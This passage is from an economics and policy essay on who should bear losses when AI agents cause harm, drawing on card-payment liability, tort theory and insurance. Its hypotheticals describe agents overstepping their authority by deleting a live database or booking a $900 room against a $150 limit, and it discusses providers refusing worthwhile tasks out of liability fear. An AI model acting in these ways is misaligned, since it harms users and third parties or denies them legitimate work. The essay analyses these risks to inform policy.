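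Merchants' losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold after the change, although Hayashi and colleagues found that total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments had not increased. So at first the rule mostly moved losses from one business to another. Liability got people to install the approved technology, but it couldn't make up for gaps in that technology. If a law excused from liability every agent provider that installed an automated reviewer, most would probably install one, and the number of accidents would depend on how good the reviewers were.

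### When security costs a merchant sales

Chip readers hardly inconvenience shoppers, but the first version of 3-D Secure, a system for checking online card payments, interrupted checkout with a window that asked for a password. American merchants normally bear the loss from online fraud. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) explains that the card issuer bears it instead when a payment has passed through 3-D Secure.

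Few merchants took the offer. *Why 3-Domain Secure should be adopted in the U.S* (Pandy, 2017) reports that about 3% of American merchants used the system in 2013 and about 10% by early 2017. The window confused shoppers, and many abandoned their purchases.

The merchants' decision makes sense. In 2021, online fraud cost merchants 13.4 cents per $100 of debit-card sales on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks. For a merchant who earns $20 on every $100 of sales, a password step that eliminated that loss would still lose money if it drove away more than 1 sale in 150. Agent providers face a similar choice whenever a safeguard annoys customers, and the providers often don't pay for the accidents anyway.

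US banks made the bargain even less attractive by often declining payments that requested 3-D Secure, because they took the request itself as a sign of fraud, according to Batra and Blujdea's *The conversion paradox*. PayPal's *The Evolution of Payment Authentication* reports a 4.5% increase in payments declined for suspected fraud. A newer version of 3-D Secure asks shoppers for an extra check only when a purchase looks risky, much the same improvement that automated review made to approval prompts.

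Murdoch and Anderson argue in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* that 3-D Secure spread widely because it let merchants and banks shed liability. Merchants passed the loss to banks, which passed it to customers through their terms. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made customers "financially responsible for all uses" of its version. The security was poor. Shoppers couldn't see the web address of the page asking for their password, and some banks let anyone who knew a customer's date of birth choose a new password. When one of the researchers first encountered the system, he called his bank, which wrongly told him that its contractor's page was a phishing site.

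An approval prompt could serve the same purpose. If clicking "allow" counts as consent to whatever the agent does next, a provider can reduce its liability by adding prompts that nobody reads. The provider would then have a legal reason to prefer a check that stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment over one that stopped 89%. Murdoch and Anderson proposed letting liability move to customers only once the technology really lets them decide what to authorise, for instance by showing the amount and the recipient. The same rule seems right for agents.

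### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

One principle in legal scholarship for cases like these is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) traces this principle to the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi. Applying it prevents accidents without the expense of two people taking the same precaution.

Providers can prevent many agent accidents more cheaply than anyone else. If a provider with a million users spends $2 million a year on a better reviewer, that costs $2 per user per year. A programmer who reads a hundred prompts a day spends more than $8 worth of time on them daily. But the provider can't know that a folder called "old" contains the only copy of a company's accounts. The user can say so, or keep a backup.

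The principle works badly when nobody knows in advance which side a court will hold liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that each side's care then also protects the other from liability, so both have a reason to take too little. They argue that fines for breaking a rule of conduct work better because they apply whether or not an accident happens, though they acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator. The problem seems likely to arise with agents, since providers usually can't see whether users have backups and users can't see how good the reviewer is. Rules that set out beforehand what each side must do would help.

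### When buyers misjudge the risk

Liability affects how many people buy a product as well as how safe it is. Polinsky and Rogerson (1982), in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, asked which liability rule is best when customers underestimate the harm they will suffer. Under strict liability, the producer pays for harm however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care.

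In a hypothetical market, an agent costs $10 a month to run. Careful engineering adds $8 to that cost and cuts the user's expected losses from $30 to $10. Users notice only a quarter of the risk, so they value this $20 improvement at $5 and won't pay the extra $8. The table compares the agent's full cost, including losses, with its apparent cost to users, which is the price plus the losses they expect to bear.

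| Rule | Careful engineering? | Real cost | Seems to cost, if sold at cost | Seems to cost, with a $7.50 markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | $28 | $28 | $35.50 |
| Negligence | Yes | $28 | $20.50 | $28 |
| No liability | No | $40 | $17.50 | $25 |

With strong competition and strict liability, an agent's price includes the harm it causes, so people buy it only if it is worth its full cost. Polinsky and Rogerson call this the best possible outcome. A negligence rule produces an equally safe agent, but users bear $10 of losses and notice only $2.50, so too many people buy it.

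A provider with market power can add a markup, which under strict liability deters people who would have benefited from the agent. Under negligence, the users' mistake offsets the markup, and in this example it does so exactly. Polinsky and Rogerson find that when the provider has even more market power, having no liability can be best, because the benefit of the extra sales exceeds the harm from the extra accidents.

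That last result is a weak argument for leaving agent providers alone. Switching costs give them some market power, but users can choose among several products, and many developers have moved to cheaper models. The economic model behind the result also includes only harm to customers, and selling more of a careless agent is a worse idea if it also harms others, for example by deleting their files.

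Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, raise a more serious objection. On average, the two sides in a case spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Studies of several widely sold products found that product liability had not measurably improved safety. Polinsky and Shavell think customers and regulators were already putting enough pressure on the makers.

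Polinsky and Shavell's argument against liability doesn't fit agents well, because customers rarely learn how often an agent causes damage and regulators don't inspect most agents. They also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Legal expenses are still a problem for small losses, though. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $200 restaurant fee, so a cheap way to dispute the payment would help more than a right to sue.

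### When an agent spends too much

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that existing US law doesn't treat an AI agent as legally responsible, so a person or a company has to bear the loss.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room for up to $150, and it books a non-refundable one for $900. If a thief had stolen the traveller's debit card and spent $900, the traveller could limit the loss to $50 by reporting the theft promptly. But the traveller gave the agent the card details. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, the law behind Regulation E presumes that a customer who did this authorised the payment, even if the agent went beyond the customer's intentions. The traveller would then bear the full $900.

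A credit-card payment counts as authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority to make it. Goodwin thinks an agent arguably has that authority even when it exceeds its instructions, though credit-card law gives customers another way to dispute some purchases. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns banks that they could have to pay for agents' mistakes, partly because Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. Goodwin's reading seems more likely when the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested. More generally, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) says it is "wide open" who pays when agents harm consumers.

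FBT Gibbons, also a law firm, calls purchases like the $900 room "misauthorized". They differ from fraud because the customer gave the agent some authority, and from ordinary purchases because the agent misused it. Settling such a dispute means establishing what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

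Payment companies are trying to fill this gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what information each participant received. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says these records don't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol goes further. According to FBT Gibbons, it checks whether the network has approved the agent and rejects payments beyond the customer's limits.

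Visa's protocol would stop the $900 booking, but it would allow a $140 room in the wrong city. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A spending limit still caps the loss from a bad decision, and the user only has to set it once.

For now, sellers are in a poor position when a buyer's agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that people whose agents buy the wrong thing will return it or ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. A successful chargeback costs the seller the revenue and a fee. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling chargeback disputes, notes that the seller remains responsible for the sale under OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol. It also reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 gave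 agent platforms new duties but created no separate rules for disputes.

The hotel could not have known about the $150 limit, so making it pay would do little to prevent the mistake. Sellers who keep losing money this way might refuse all orders from agents, which would hurt careful providers along with careless ones.

### Contracts and product law

In areas other than payments, contracts often leave the user with most of the loss. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240, which would cover 2.4% of a $10,000 loss. Open-source licences usually offer no warranty.

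The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes producers liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of negligence. Contracts can't remove that liability. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not data used for work or purely financial losses. Someone whose agent erased the family photos might have a claim, but a shop that lost its order records would not, nor would the traveller with the $900 room.

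The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act is more relevant to the traveller's problem. According to Chargeflow, the proposal of 11 November 2026 covers consumer contracts made by AI agents. It would require settings that let consumers control the agent, and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council still have to consider it.

American law is more scattered. Since January 2026, California has barred companies and users from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, proposed treating AI systems as products. In Canada, a tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger in 2024 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. That decision concerned a company's own chatbot, but by the same logic a person who uses an agent to deal with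 others may be responsible for what it does.

### One deleted database under three rules

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to "clear out the old test data", and the agent deletes the live order database. The shop has no backup and loses $10,000. An agent with full access makes such a mistake once every 250 months on average, an expected loss of $40 a month, while a restricted agent makes it once every 1,000 months, an expected loss of $10 a month.

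The restrictions cause $10 of friction a month. A backup costs $1 a month but only halves the loss, because the shop would still lose recent orders and some business. The owner notices half of the risk. Both agents would cost the same if providers had no liability.

| Who pays | Owner's choice of agent | Backup? | Monthly cost of friction, backup and expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Full access | Yes | $21 |
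| The provider | Restricted | No | $20 |
| Both, equally at fault | Restricted | Yes | $16 |

If the user pays for the harm, the owner keeps a backup because it is cheap. With a backup in place, restricting the agent would save another $15 a month, but the owner notices only $7.50 of that, so they reject restrictions that add $10 of friction.

If the provider pays for the harm, it adds the expected loss to its price. Full access becomes $30 a month more expensive, so the shop's owner switches to the restricted agent. But the owner no longer gains anything from keeping a backup, and the provider can't see whether there is one. The owner therefore drops the backup, which saves the shop $1 a month but raises the provider's expected loss by $5.

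Under the last rule, a court splits the loss equally between the provider, whose agent misread the request, and the owner, whose instruction was vague. If most users keep backups, full access costs $7.50 a month more than the restricted agent. The owner also notices $3.75 of the extra risk they would bear themselves. Together, these amounts outweigh the friction of using the restricted agent. The owner's half of the loss is also just large enough to make keeping a backup seem worthwhile.

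Sharing the loss works best here because each side has a useful precaution to take, but it wouldn't always. If the owner noticed only a quarter of the risk, the backup would no longer seem worth $1. A real court would also vary the shares, for instance by blaming an owner more for ignoring a clear warning about full access. Someone has to prove all this, and the legal fees could easily exceed a $10,000 loss. Good logs would make a sharing rule much cheaper to apply.

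The first rule works much less well when the data belong to someone else. A user with $2,000 in savings has little to lose from a $10,000 claim, and may give the agent full access even after understanding the danger. One solution is to make the provider pay whatever the user can't. The provider would then include the risk of paying the other $8,000 in the agent's price.

### What insurance could do

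An insurer could charge more for risky settings even if the law left the loss with the user. If the shop had a backup, the insurer would expect to pay $20 a month in claims with full access and $5 with the restricted agent. If it passed the difference on, the owner would save $15 in premiums for $10 of friction. The owner could compare the two prices without understanding the risk.

But an owner who notices only half of the risk will think both policies cost about twice what they are worth, and may not buy either. Insurance is therefore more likely to change behaviour if clients or lenders require it. It also creates its own moral hazard, since a fully insured owner has no reason to keep the backup. Insurers usually limit this with deductibles and conditions. For agents, the conditions could include tested backups and a ban on full access to live systems, both of which an employer's administrator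 can enforce and an insurer can check.

Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion has more reason to be careful, if it knows about the exclusion before an accident happens.

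### Overcautious providers, small firms and free software

Providers that pay for every accident may refuse too many tasks. Suppose a task is worth $50 to the user and carries $1 of expected damage, but the provider earns only 10 cents from it. The task is worth doing, but a fully liable provider that charges a flat subscription would rather refuse it. Liability may have had this effect on American banks, which were reluctant to approve payments that came with a 3-D Secure request because the request could leave them with the loss. However, the banks also saw these requests as a sign of fraud. Providers could avoid the problem by charging extra for risky tasks. Lawmakers could also adopt a negligence rule, which would make providers liable only when they fail to use reasonable checks.

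Liability can also favour large companies. When the chip-card rule took effect, some small and medium-sized merchants had already bought new terminals but were still waiting for the certification they needed to use them. Hayashi and colleagues report that payment processors may have certified large merchants first. The small ones remained liable for fraud that their new equipment could have prevented. Visa later gave some relief, such as not passing on counterfeit fraud below $25 to merchants. Among AI providers, a large company can pay a few big claims out of revenue, while one claim could close a start-up. A cap on damages would help the start-up survive, but its victims would bear any losses above the cap.

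Free open-source agents are the hardest case. If commercial providers have to add expected losses to their prices, a free agent such as OpenClaw looks even cheaper by comparison. The EU directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers but leaves people harmed by the software without a producer to sue. Making the company behind the underlying model pay wouldn't be a good alternative, because that company doesn't decide whether somebody else's software runs in a sandbox.

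Companies that sell one-click installation of a free agent are better candidates because they earn money from it, they choose the initial settings, and a victim can find them. Card networks could also refuse payments from agents they haven't approved, including free ones. Neither measure would affect someone who runs a free agent and a downloaded model on their own computer and never uses it to buy anything. If that agent damages another person's property, its user may be the only one left to pay.
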